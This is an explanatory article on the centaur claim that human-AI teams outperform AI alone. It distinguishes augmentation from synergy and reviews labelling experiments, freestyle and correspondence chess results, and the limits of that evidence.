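# Human-AI teams versus AI alone in games and creative work: the centaur model and its limits

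## What does the centaur claim say, and what would show it to be true?

The centaur model is the claim that a person working with an AI system does better than the AI system alone. In such a team, called a centaur, the person helps decide the output. Examples include a chess player who consults a program and then picks the move, and a writer who asks a chatbot for ten opening lines and keeps one. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. It spread from computer-assisted chess, and people now apply it to writing, art, idea generation and software.

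Garry Kasparov introduced the practice as "advanced chess" in 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him when he was world champion. Each player could use chess engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, wrote that the aim was "the highest level of chess ever played". Some writers credit Kasparov with coining the term "centaur", but word historians on the American Dialect Society's mailing list have not been able to confirm it. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, found the word in an online chess discussion from December 2001, where one player used it and another had to ask what it meant.

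*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the hope behind the word back to two computing pioneers of the early 1960s, J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Chess later seemed to show that such a partnership could succeed, especially when two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Proponents argue by analogy that, since people with machines still beat machines alone after machines overtook people at chess, people will keep a useful place beside AI in other work too. Not everyone who uses the analogy expects that place to last. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that software engineering is in a "centaur phase" that may be "very brief" (Axios, *AI's "centaur phase"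 consumes Silicon Valley*, 2026).

### Augmentation and synergy

Defenders of the centaur model often cite evidence for a weaker claim, namely that AI helps people. The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let P stand for performance on some measure, such as the share of answers that are correct. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, define two quantities:

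- Augmentation = P(team) − P(person)
- Synergy = P(team) − max[P(person), P(AI)]

Here "max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. If augmentation is above zero, the person does better with the AI than without it. If synergy is above zero, the team does better than either member alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi call any synergy below zero negative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), defines synergy the same way but uses "negative synergy" only when the team does worse than each member would alone.

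Only synergy gives a performance reason to keep the person in the task. If the AI alone scores higher than the team, anyone who wants the best score should take the person out, however much the AI was helping. There can be other reasons to keep a person. Law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it makes sense to measure augmentation in such cases. They add that a person may be worth having to deal with rare but very damaging errors, which an average score can't reveal. But these are separate arguments, and neither they nor evidence that AI improves people's work shows that the team performs best.

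The two quantities are tied together. When the person is the better of the two, they are the same number. When the AI is better,

synergy = augmentation − [P(AI) − P(person)].

A team beats the AI alone only if the AI's help improves the person's performance by more than the AI's lead over that person. A weak player can gain hundreds of rating points from a strong engine and still leave the team weaker than the engine alone. Synergy on a task can also change over time, because once the AI is ahead of the person, the team must improve as fast as the AI to keep its advantage. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks where a team of people and machines outperforms its stronger member and tasks where that member does at least as well alone. They expect the boundary to move with the relative skill of person and machine, how they split the work and who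 has the final say.

This is why an experiment needs an AI-only condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Without one, the researcher knows P(person) and P(team) but not the AI's lead. Such an experiment can count against synergy, because a team that does no better than the person cannot be doing better than both, but it can never establish synergy, however large the team's gain over the person. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the few studies measuring performance with generative AI mostly report results for the person and the team but not for the AI alone. For some outcomes, though, an AI-only condition is impossible. If the question is what a chess player learns from a machine, the machine has no score of its own to compare, so a study can only show augmentation.

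### Two results from one experiment

The same experimental design produced both outcomes. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) paid online workers to label thirty items each. One task was to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and another was to identify birds in photographs from a choice of ten species. Some workers were unaided, and others saw an AI's answer before giving their own. Vaccaro and colleagues report the accuracies, and the last two columns show differences between them in percentage points.

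| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69 − 55 = +14 | 69 − 73 = −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 90 − 81 = +9 | 90 − 81 = +9 |

Working with the AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 points on the birds, but only the bird teams outscored both people alone and the AI alone. On the hotel reviews, the AI alone led people by 18 points, so the teams' 14-point gain left them below the score they would have reached by accepting all of its answers. On the birds, people alone already outscored the AI, so their whole gain counts as synergy.

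The study's design explains some of this. The AI was a mock-up whose answers Cabrera and colleagues had fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another, or 22 of 30 overall (73%). The workers were told it was 90% accurate. On the difficult items, some workers also saw a warning stating how often the AI failed on that type of item. The team figures in the table probably come from these workers. Their gains over unaided workers had confidence intervals (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 6 to 22 points for the reviews and 0 to 16 points for the birds. The table's gains of 14 and 9 points are near the middle of those intervals.

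In the bird task, workers who saw the AI's answer without a warning confused two similar woodpeckers more often than workers who had no AI, and the warning removed that loss. In the hotel review task, the warnings made no detectable difference on the difficult items. This is a little surprising because a review has only two possible labels, so a worker who learns that the AI is right 20% of the time on a certain kind of review can reverse its answer. The workers did not achieve synergy in this task, although it was possible: reversing the AI on both difficult groups and accepting it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, well above the AI alone.

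Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are less accurate than an AI are also bad at judging when to override its answer. The bird and hotel results fit this, but the experiment's third task, classifying satellite images, fits less well. Unaided workers scored about 90% on it, far above the AI, yet Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people with and without the AI. Being more accurate than the AI may help a team reach synergy, but evidently does not guarantee it. The groups were small, at 25 people each before exclusions, and the gain on the birds only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). The figures show how the two measures can give different results, but they are weak evidence about how people and AI perform at identifying birds.

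### Kinds of task and kinds of machine

Both examples are decision tasks, which involve picking from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro and colleagues also count giving a number, such as a price estimate, as a decision. A creation task has an open-ended product, such as a story, an image or an idea. Of the 370 comparisons they collected, 336 came from decision tasks and 34 from creation tasks, so they have much less evidence about creative work. Choosing a chess move is a decision task because the rules fix the legal moves. Creative work often involves decisions too. Someone who asks an AI for ten slogans and keeps one has made a choice inside a creation task, and may be good at choosing slogans without being good at writing them.

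The type of task also affects how hard it is to include the AI-only condition. In a decision task with a fixed set of AI answers, the researcher needs only to calculate the score of someone who accepts every answer. In a creation task, someone has to write the AI's instructions, decide how many attempts it gets and have its results rated by the same judges who rate the team's work. Careless instructions make the AI look worse and the team look better by comparison.

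Chess and creative work also involve different machines. A classical chess engine keeps an exact record of the board, searches possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best prospects. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making such predictions one after another. It can play chess by treating the moves as text, but nothing in its design guarantees that it keeps track of the pieces. Of the 28 language-model studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi found, 18 test whether the model's moves are legal or its picture of the board is consistent. A human partner can weigh a hunch against the score an engine gives each move it considers. A language model instead produces a draft, often with a fluent explanation of why it is good, and that explanation may be wrong.

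### Hedges' g and Elo ratings

Researchers who pool experiments need a common unit, because one team reports the percentage of correct answers and another reports marks out of seven. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

g = J × (average of team − average of baseline) / standard deviation

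Tests of augmentation compare the team with a baseline of the person alone, while tests of synergy use the better of the person and the AI as the baseline. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the team's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores and multiplied by J, a correction for small samples. J is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants, so with fifty people it shrinks the result by less than 2%. If unaided people average 60 points, teams average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse than the baseline.

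A weakness of g is that it depends on how much scores vary. The same five-point gain would give a g of 1 if scores had a standard deviation of 5, so a study of very similar participants can report a larger effect than a study of a mixed group with the same gain. Vaccaro and colleagues use g to find that human-AI teams on average beat people alone but fall short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. They warn that their sample mixes doctors, students and online workers, which limits comparison.

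Chess has its own unit. The Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns a difference in playing strength into an expected score, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated R₁ who meets a player rated R₂ should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. After each game, ratings move up or down according to how far the result differed from the expected score. Only differences between ratings matter, and only among players who have played one another or share opponents. A centaur rated 2700 on a list of centaurs is therefore not necessarily as strong as an engine rated 2700 on a list of engines. To test for synergy using Elo, the team and the engine have to play in the same pool, on comparable hardware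 and with the same thinking time.

### Results in games, opinions in creative work

Games suit the centaur question because P is hardly in dispute. Somebody wins or the game is drawn, and the result does not depend on anyone's taste. Ciancarini and Pareschi call chess unusually precise in this respect, since researchers can also check single moves against test positions or an engine's evaluation. Using an engine's evaluation needs some care in a study of centaurs because, unlike game results, it automatically counts against a person who overrides that engine, even when the override was right.

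Stories and advertising ideas have no final score, so researchers usually ask judges to rate them, and judges differ in expertise and taste. Even when everyone accepts the ratings, researchers must still decide what to count. Suppose an AI alone writes ten slogans that average 7 out of 10, with a best of 8, and most of them are much alike. A team writes ten that average 6, with a best of 9, and no two are similar. If the person alone does worse than both, synergy is −1 on the average and +1 on the best item. A company that needs one slogan should prefer the team, while a publisher who prints all ten might prefer the AI. Ratings of single items also can't capture variety, meaning how much the works in a set differ from one another. Vaccaro and colleagues note that most of the experiments they pooled used a single measure of accuracy and left out time and cost.

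Chess offers a convenient yardstick for testing the centaur claim, but chess researchers have mostly studied other things. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 "study families" from 2023 to 2026, counting a preprint and its published version as one, and list human-AI collaboration among the less explored parts of the literature. Sixty-three of the 84 deal with how a player or program selects its action. Seven evaluate human-AI synergy or complementarity, none of them with a language model, and the category does not separate real synergy from augmentation. The map begins in 2023, years after the best-known contests between centaurs and engines, for which the main evidence is the tournament tables.

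## Did human-computer teams beat computers in the freestyle chess tournaments?

Kasparov played the first match of advanced chess, six games against Veselin Topalov, in León, Spain, in June 1998. Both were grandmasters, the highest title in chess. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He attributed the difference to the computers both players used at León, which cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. His explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of games. No engine played on its own at León, so the match could not test whether a human with a computer plays better than a computer alone.

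Centaurs and engines played in the same events in the eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, held on an internet chess server belonging to the German software company ChessBase. Entrants could use any engine, database or adviser, or leave an engine to play by itself. The sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, also owned Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. By then the best engines were already ahead of unaided people. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that Hydra and Fritz, an engine running on a laptop, had each scored 3.5 out of 4 against top grandmasters in October 2004. The teams therefore had to beat the engines to show synergy.

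### Two amateurs win in 2005

The first tournament began in May 2005 with a qualifier for 48 entrants. The best eleven joined titled players and leading computer teams in a main stage of 43, and eight teams advanced to knockout matches. Each side had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move.

PAL entered Hydra twice, on two different machines, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The 16-processor machine played with no human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8. The 32-processor machine played with some human intervention and scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals. The Hydra team said the 32-processor machine was running a version that had been installed two days before the start and not fully tested, but reported no problem with the 16-processor machine.

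One unassisted machine, Dieb Fritz, reached the quarter-finals. It was a four-processor server that examined about five million positions a second, and it lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. From this, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity on the planet. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 43 entries were titled players with computers and how many were engines alone.

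The remaining team, ZackS, won the tournament and $10,000. Spectators suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov himself, was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and about 1400. On the way they knocked out Jörg Blauert, an International Master, and then Kosyrev. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against someone rated 2600. (The ratings come from different lists, so this is approximate.)

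In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen explained how they worked. They used three ordinary home computers and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, occasionally consulting two others. For each move they usually chose three or fewer candidates, based on their experience of similar positions or on agreement between the engines. Each then explored different continuations. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

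They were weak players but very experienced engine users. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. The pair said their strengths included opening preparation and knowledge of how each engine evaluated different types of position.

Both showed in the decisive game of the final. At move 16 they were still following Stephen's preparation, with a move he knew from a correspondence game, and were about eight minutes ahead on the clock. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and moved their queen instead, hoping to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. They won, but the win doesn't show whether their move was better than the engines' choice.

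### What Kasparov observed and what he inferred

The result led Kasparov to write the best-known sentence about centaurs. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

He had observed only the order of finish, in which two amateurs with three computers placed ahead of grandmasters with computers and ahead of Hydra. He inferred that they won because they were better at "coaching" their machines. This is plausible, but nobody had compared the teams' processes. Most of the other qualifiers kept their methods to themselves, so the main reason for calling the grandmasters' process inferior was that they lost. "Process" here also includes months of opening preparation and thousands of hours with particular engines. These are human skills, and Cramton and Stephen were "weak" only at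 playing chess unaided.

If the process was what mattered, ZackS should have kept doing well, and later results partly support this. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, played in the tournaments as Ciron and reported on them for ChessBase. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) published a rating list based on 2,445 freestyle games. ZackS ranked 33rd of 118, scoring 57.7% over 65 games. That put the team above some entries led by grandmasters, including Tony Kosten and Petr Hába, so the amateurs' success against stronger players was more than a single lucky run. But they were no longer near the top, having finished seventh of ten in the spring 2007 final and 54th in the main stage that June.

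The evidence was weaker for the half of Kasparov's claim about "a strong computer alone". In 2005 it consisted largely of eight games by an unassisted Hydra and the elimination of Dieb Fritz. The next tournament was a better test of engines.

### Engines playing alone

The spring 2006 tournament had 146 entrants and a faster clock, 45 minutes a side plus 5 seconds a move. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, let the engine Rybka play alone on a single Pentium computer. It won the main stage with 7.5 out of 8, one and a half points ahead of anyone else. Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counted nearly 100 centaurs, 24 entrants who never intervened and 25 who switched between intervening and letting the engine play alone. At least three of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. By those counts, an entrant who never intervened was at least twice as likely as a centaur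 to reach the final.

The organisers planned to go back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds so that people could play "a more constructive role" against the engines, as Nickel explained in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. About 30 engines played alone with the slower clock that summer. Three reached the tie-breaks and none reached the final, which fits the idea that people need time to add anything. But the organisers had chosen the clock partly to help people compete with the engines. Nickel (2006) also thought, in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, that a different outcome had been equally possible.

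A year later, in June 2007, the slower clock no longer stopped engines from qualifying. About half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, classed five of the ten qualifiers as engine-only. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running Rybka without human help, took first place. The table gives Nickel's figures for these three tournaments.

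| Tournament | Clock | Entrants | Engines playing alone | Finalists that qualified as engines alone | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2006 | 45 min + 5 s | 146 | 24 | 3 or 4 of 8 | Zor_champ (Hydra) |
| Summer 2006 | 60 min + 15 s | over 100 | about 30 | 0 of 8 | Rajlich (centaur team) |
| Summer 2007 | 60 min + 15 s | 112 | about half | 5 of 10 | Rajlich (centaur team) |

Centaurs had no consistent advantage in the open main stages, but they did better in the finals. Vasik Rajlich, the International Master who wrote Rybka, won twice with his team, Rajlich. The Danish mathematician Dagh Nielsen, a club player rated 2163, won in spring 2007 as the only person on his team. Before the summer 2007 final, Nickel wrote that an engine-only entrant could become champion for the first time. He therefore counted the spring 2006 champion, Zor_champ, as a centaur, although the evidence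 that it was one is weak.

### Who was playing for Hydra?

Zor_champ, which won the spring 2006 final, was the name under which Hydra played from Abu Dhabi. In 2005 its operators had said that nobody intervened in its games. Before the 2006 final, ChessBase announced that "four pure engines" had qualified, a count that must have included Zor_champ. Yet ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18* later described the champion as a centaur who had not relied completely on Hydra, though it qualified part of this with "we must assume". That autumn ChessBase was still reporting widespread rumours that Zor_champ combined Hydra with other engines in centaur style, but it had no details. A person probably took part in the winning entry, but what that person did is unknown, so the victory is poor evidence for either side.

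Nickel himself had beaten Hydra in slower games. In 2005, with the help of other programs, he won both games of a correspondence match that lasted about six months. He then drew a third game against the 32-processor version, finishing in December. He had days for each move, so he could leave his programs searching for hours and test a plan thoroughly before committing to it. The Hydra project had beaten Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5 that June, so Nickel's results were remarkable for someone of modest strength in over-the-board chess. They fit the idea that slow play favours the centaur, but three games by one correspondence specialist are too few to measure the size of the advantage.

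### Preparation, hardware and luck

Both engines that won a main stage did much worse in the final. Mission Control scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main stage and 4 out of 9 in the final, where it finished sixth. Nickel's rating list gives Varkey's Rybka 70% from 15 games, which matches the eight rounds of the main stage plus the seven of the final. If those are the same games, Rybka scored 7.5 out of 8 and then 3 out of 7.

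The finalists were stronger opponents, so some decline was likely anyway. They also had time to prepare for a known engine, and Nickel thought this was why Varkey's Rybka fell back. In spring 2007, two teams that had qualified with engines alone switched to centaur play for the final. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, inferred that they did not trust an automatic engine against special preparation. One of them tied for third and the other came last. Steering a known engine into an opening it handles badly is a real human contribution, but the team can do much of that work before the game starts. Such preparation also helps less against an unfamiliar opponent, which may partly explain why the engines did so well in the main stages.

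The teams' hardware differed widely. Nielsen won using his own computer and a four-core machine lent by Rajlich, while Nickel had access to an eight-core machine. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, argued that human positional ideas, not hardware, decided the summer 2006 final. He may have been right, but he relied on his own impression, and his team had played in the earlier rounds. Many teams also ran several engines at once, so a team that beat a single engine may have owed its success to the extra engines. A program could combine the engines' recommendations without any person.

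The closest thing to a controlled comparison happened by accident in spring 2006, when several entrants used Rybka. In the main stage, Rajlich's team, which included a grandmaster and a second International Master, scored 6, while Varkey's unassisted Rybka scored 7.5. In the final, the team finished second, ahead of another unassisted Rybka in third. The two stages gave opposite results, and the computers were not identical.

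Entrants also chose whether to intervene, and Nickel reported that some centaurs handed over to their engines to escape the stress, while some engine operators took over when a program disappointed them. The labels "centaur" and "engine" are therefore unreliable. For example, Dennis Breder, an International Master who finished fourth in the summer 2007 final, was one of the "centaurs" that Nickel said had dominated it, but he intervened in only two of his nine games.

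The results also depended partly on luck. Three-quarters of the games in the summer 2006 final were draws, and one win with six draws was enough for second place. Another finalist lost a game after a slip of the mouse. In the summer 2007 final, 62% of games were draws, and the Rajlich team finished two points ahead of Mission Control. Two equally strong players would finish at least that far apart by chance more than one time in ten over nine games.

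The rating list has the same problem. Varkey's Rybka ranked first at 2754, above every centaur, but it played only 15 games, and those results are consistent with a true rating anywhere from about 2620 to 2950. The bottom of that range is close to ZackS's rating. Rajlich ranked second at 2740 over 62 games, which is better evidence of lasting strength.

### Grading the moves instead of the results

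A tournament game yields one result but dozens of moves, so grading the moves produces far more data. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study. He graded the moves with the engine Stockfish 4, searching 19 half-moves deep (a half-move is a move by one side). Each data point was one player's performance of at least 100 moves in an event or part of a long match. Regan compared 850 such performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 425 from international computer tournaments of the same years and 424 from CEGT, a project that runs long matches between engines.

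He ranked all of them on three measures:

- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice.
- Average error is how much value each move gave up, in Stockfish's estimation. If Stockfish rates its own choice at +0.50 pawns and the move played at +0.30, the error is 0.20.
- Scaled error adjusts for how far ahead one side is, because players, and people especially, give up more when a position is already unbalanced.

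For both error measures, Regan excluded positions where one side was ahead by more than three pawns. The freestyle and computer groups were almost the same size, so freestyle players would hold about half of the top places if the groups did not differ. On move-matching, freestyle players held 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they held slightly less than half.

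These results are compatible because move-matching counts every departure from Stockfish's choice the same, whether the move played is just as good or loses the game. Suppose one player matches 60 moves in 100 and gives up an average of 0.10 pawns on the other 40, while another matches only 50 but gives up an average of 0.06 on the rest. The second player has the lower average error over all 100 moves, 0.03 pawns against 0.04, despite matching fewer of them. Average error is closer to what matters in a game, and on that measure freestyle play was not ahead.

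Freestyle teams may also have had an advantage on move-matching that had little to do with strength. Many of them, like ZackS, looked for moves that several engines agreed on. Another engine is likely to choose those moves too, whether or not they are the best. The engines may have had lower error partly because they had more time. Regan traced freestyle's weaker showing on error to the CEGT matches, in which each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves. Most freestyle players had about an hour for the whole game.

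Regan recognised the risks of using an engine to judge moves. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, which could have overrated the many freestyle teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka. He therefore repeated the work with Stockfish, which existed only as an ancestor program when the tournaments took place. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players did, which adds to the risk of marking good moves as errors. Regan argued that the method still captures the overall quality of play. That is reasonable for averages over hundreds of moves, but much less so for any single decision to override an engine.

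A more serious problem for the centaur claim is that the freestyle group seems to have included engines playing alone. Regan used the entire set of PAL/CSS tournaments and does not mention removing entrants who let their engines play unassisted, who made up about half the field by June 2007. His study therefore seems to compare freestyle tournaments with computer tournaments, rather than centaurs with engines. The strong move-matching result could come partly from unassisted copies of Rybka.

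Regan also added engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event to the comparison, expecting this to make the freestyle players look worse. The freestyle players still led on move-matching, and their share of the top places for low error moved closer to their share of the whole group.

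## Do people still add playing strength to today's chess engines?

Engines kept improving after the PAL/CSS tournaments ended in 2008. In his book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen had argued that in freestyle chess a person with a computer played better than a computer alone. In a 2013 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *What are humans still good for?*, he wrote that chess might be nearing a "flip point", after which even the most talented people would add nothing to an engine or would make it worse. A discussion among users of the engine Rybka had prompted the post.

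Cowen listed four ways in which a person could help:

- cutting off unpromising lines, so that the engine spends its time on better ones
- noticing where engines disagree and making them look deeper there
- deciding which moves deserve more time on the clock
- preparing an opening trap for an engine whose habits the person knows

He expected stronger engines to gradually eliminate all of these except the use of disagreements between engines. Even that would get harder, because the person would have to search deeper to find a serious disagreement and would then struggle to decide which engine to trust. The choice was easier when one engine was known to misjudge blocked positions and another to be good at endgames.

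His answer also depended on how much time the players had. In 90-minute games, he thought the best teams had been stronger than engines alone in about 2008 but might no longer be by 2013 or 2014. Some of the Rybka users thought people still helped when they had a day for each move. Cowen said all of this needed more systematic testing.

### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

A partial test began three months later. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on a tournament he was directing on the Infinity Chess server. The 30 players all played one another, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played engines 96 times, winning 24 games, losing 13 and drawing 59. Their score of 55.7% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

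Part of that lead came from the centaurs having White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of some 30 rating points. Over 96 games, a lead that small could easily be chance. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening.

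The strength of the engine mattered too. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on unusually powerful machines, and it broke even with the centaurs over 30 games, so the centaurs' whole lead came from the other 66. Nine entrants who normally played as centaurs let an engine play alone when they had other obligations, so some of the "engine" games were theirs. A centaur team, Intagrand, won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Its win is weak evidence about synergy, because only two of the 30 entrants relied on engines throughout.

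Nickel described one game in which a person could have helped the engines. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but he exchanged into a drawn endgame because several engines scored the position after the check as about level. In later tests on a four-core computer, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. When the tester entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea, a rook sacrifice, in about half a minute. A player with the right hunch could have saved a lot of time, as Cowen's first point suggests. But Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, which was long enough for Stockfish to have found the check without his help.

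In an interview with Cowen published in May 2017, Kasparov said that a team with the right operator could still outperform the top computers. In the Infinity Chess Ultimate Challenge, which was under way at the time and offered $20,000 in prizes, an engine entered as Zor finished first and the best centaur came third.

Ozymandias and Steamhammer covered the event live in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess. Ozymandias, who was competing, published a table of results after 20 rounds. He left out forfeits and corrected some games decided by lost connections or mouse slips, so his scores are not the official ones. In his table, Zor and another engine, Soloman, had each won three games and drawn 17. Three centaurs had each won two and drawn 18, which put the best centaurs half a point behind the best engines.

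Zor had won all three of its games by round 12. Ozymandias attributed Zor's lead mostly to the pairings, which had given it two opponents rated more than 200 points lower. For 26 moves, the second opponent repeated a line that had already lost four rounds earlier. The centaur in third place, who played as Thomas A. Anderson, wrote in Ozymandias's thread *$20,000 ICUC* that he was third only because of the tie-break. The tie-break depended partly on the results of weak entrants and on a first-round opponent who had quit.

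Together, all the centaur entries in the table scored 49% over 425 games, or 51% without the three weakest. The tournament paired players with similar scores, which pulls such totals towards 50%. Ozymandias also found several games in which the server had recorded the wrong playing mode. Still, if people had been adding much strength, the centaurs as a group should have scored higher.

The players drew different conclusions. Patrik Schoupal, one of the three leading centaurs, had been competing in freestyle events since at least 2007. In a message that someone posted for him in the thread *$20,000 ICUC* (Anderson, carldaman and Ozymandias), he wrote that engines could now draw games without human help, that no person could suggest anything they hadn't already found, and that he might not play again. His testimony is strong because he was dismissing a skill at which he excelled.

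Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, disagreed. In another part of the discussion *$20,000 ICUC* (Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias), he said he played better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis. At critical moments he also compared several engines and chose an attacking move that agreed with his intuition. Ozymandias accepted that a centaur was stronger than an engine but called the difference negligible. He examined two wins that he believed were Kaan's and found that in both, the opponent's engine had followed poor moves from its opening book. Thomas Zipproth, who had built an opening library for engines, thought most of the decisive games in the event came from such book errors or from weak opponents.

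### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess should suit people best if they need time to improve on an engine's moves, because players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely. Correspondence chess also provides the longest-running record of people playing with engines.

Wins used to be common in correspondence chess. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalled that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. As late as 1996, when engines were too weak to matter much, Jon Edwards finished a North American event with nine more wins than losses. He won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws.

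Neither of those wins came from better play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributed one to a blunder that must have been a clerical error, with the opponent registering the wrong move. The other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games in otherwise satisfactory positions. Edwards played 16 games, which implies a field of 17 players and 136 games in total. Excluding the forfeiting player's games leaves 120, and The Spectator counted only one ordinary win among them, by Sergey Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick.

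Edwards nevertheless denies that the best computer won. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he granted that his machines were very powerful but described his new opening moves and long manoeuvres, which the computers checked, as "human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are weakest at long-term planning in positions where the pawns are locked, especially as the opening gives way to the middlegame.

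Edwards's best examples of winning this way are older. Against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, he reached a position from a 2014 opening book. The book gave only one move, which engines of the time rated highly because it won a pawn, but it led to an endgame in which the other side could avoid losing by setting up a blockade. Edwards found a different move that led to an endgame he won. The engines had not searched far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames. In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move that he had prepared before the game and that at first appears to lose a piece. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

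Edwards says that winning then suddenly became very hard because of neural-network engines, which judge positions with a network trained on large numbers of examples. His most ambitious plan in the 32nd final was against Osipov. With the pawns locked, he wanted to force Osipov to push one pawn three squares down the board, after which White's rooks could break through. It took him 37 moves to force the first of those steps. Forcing the next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let either player claim a draw. He tried another way and drew after 119 moves. According to The Spectator, he had spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game.

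The Osipov game is good evidence that a person can still form a plan that an engine would be unlikely to find by search alone, but it is not evidence that the plan gains points. Edwards seems to recognize this himself. He called correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine for other professions and wrote that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

Others attribute the remaining differences between players to computing power and diligence, with the win going to whoever runs the engines longest and makes no slips. The 32nd final fits this explanation well, since a slip decided one of the champion's two wins. But hardware may matter less than it appears to. Ozymandias reported that in the 2017 tournament his ordinary desktop computer, slightly sped up, performed close to servers with many more processor cores. Diligence is also a human contribution of a sort, because someone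 has to choose which lines the computer will analyse for a week, and bad choices would waste that time. Nobody has measured whether a simple program could allocate the time just as well.

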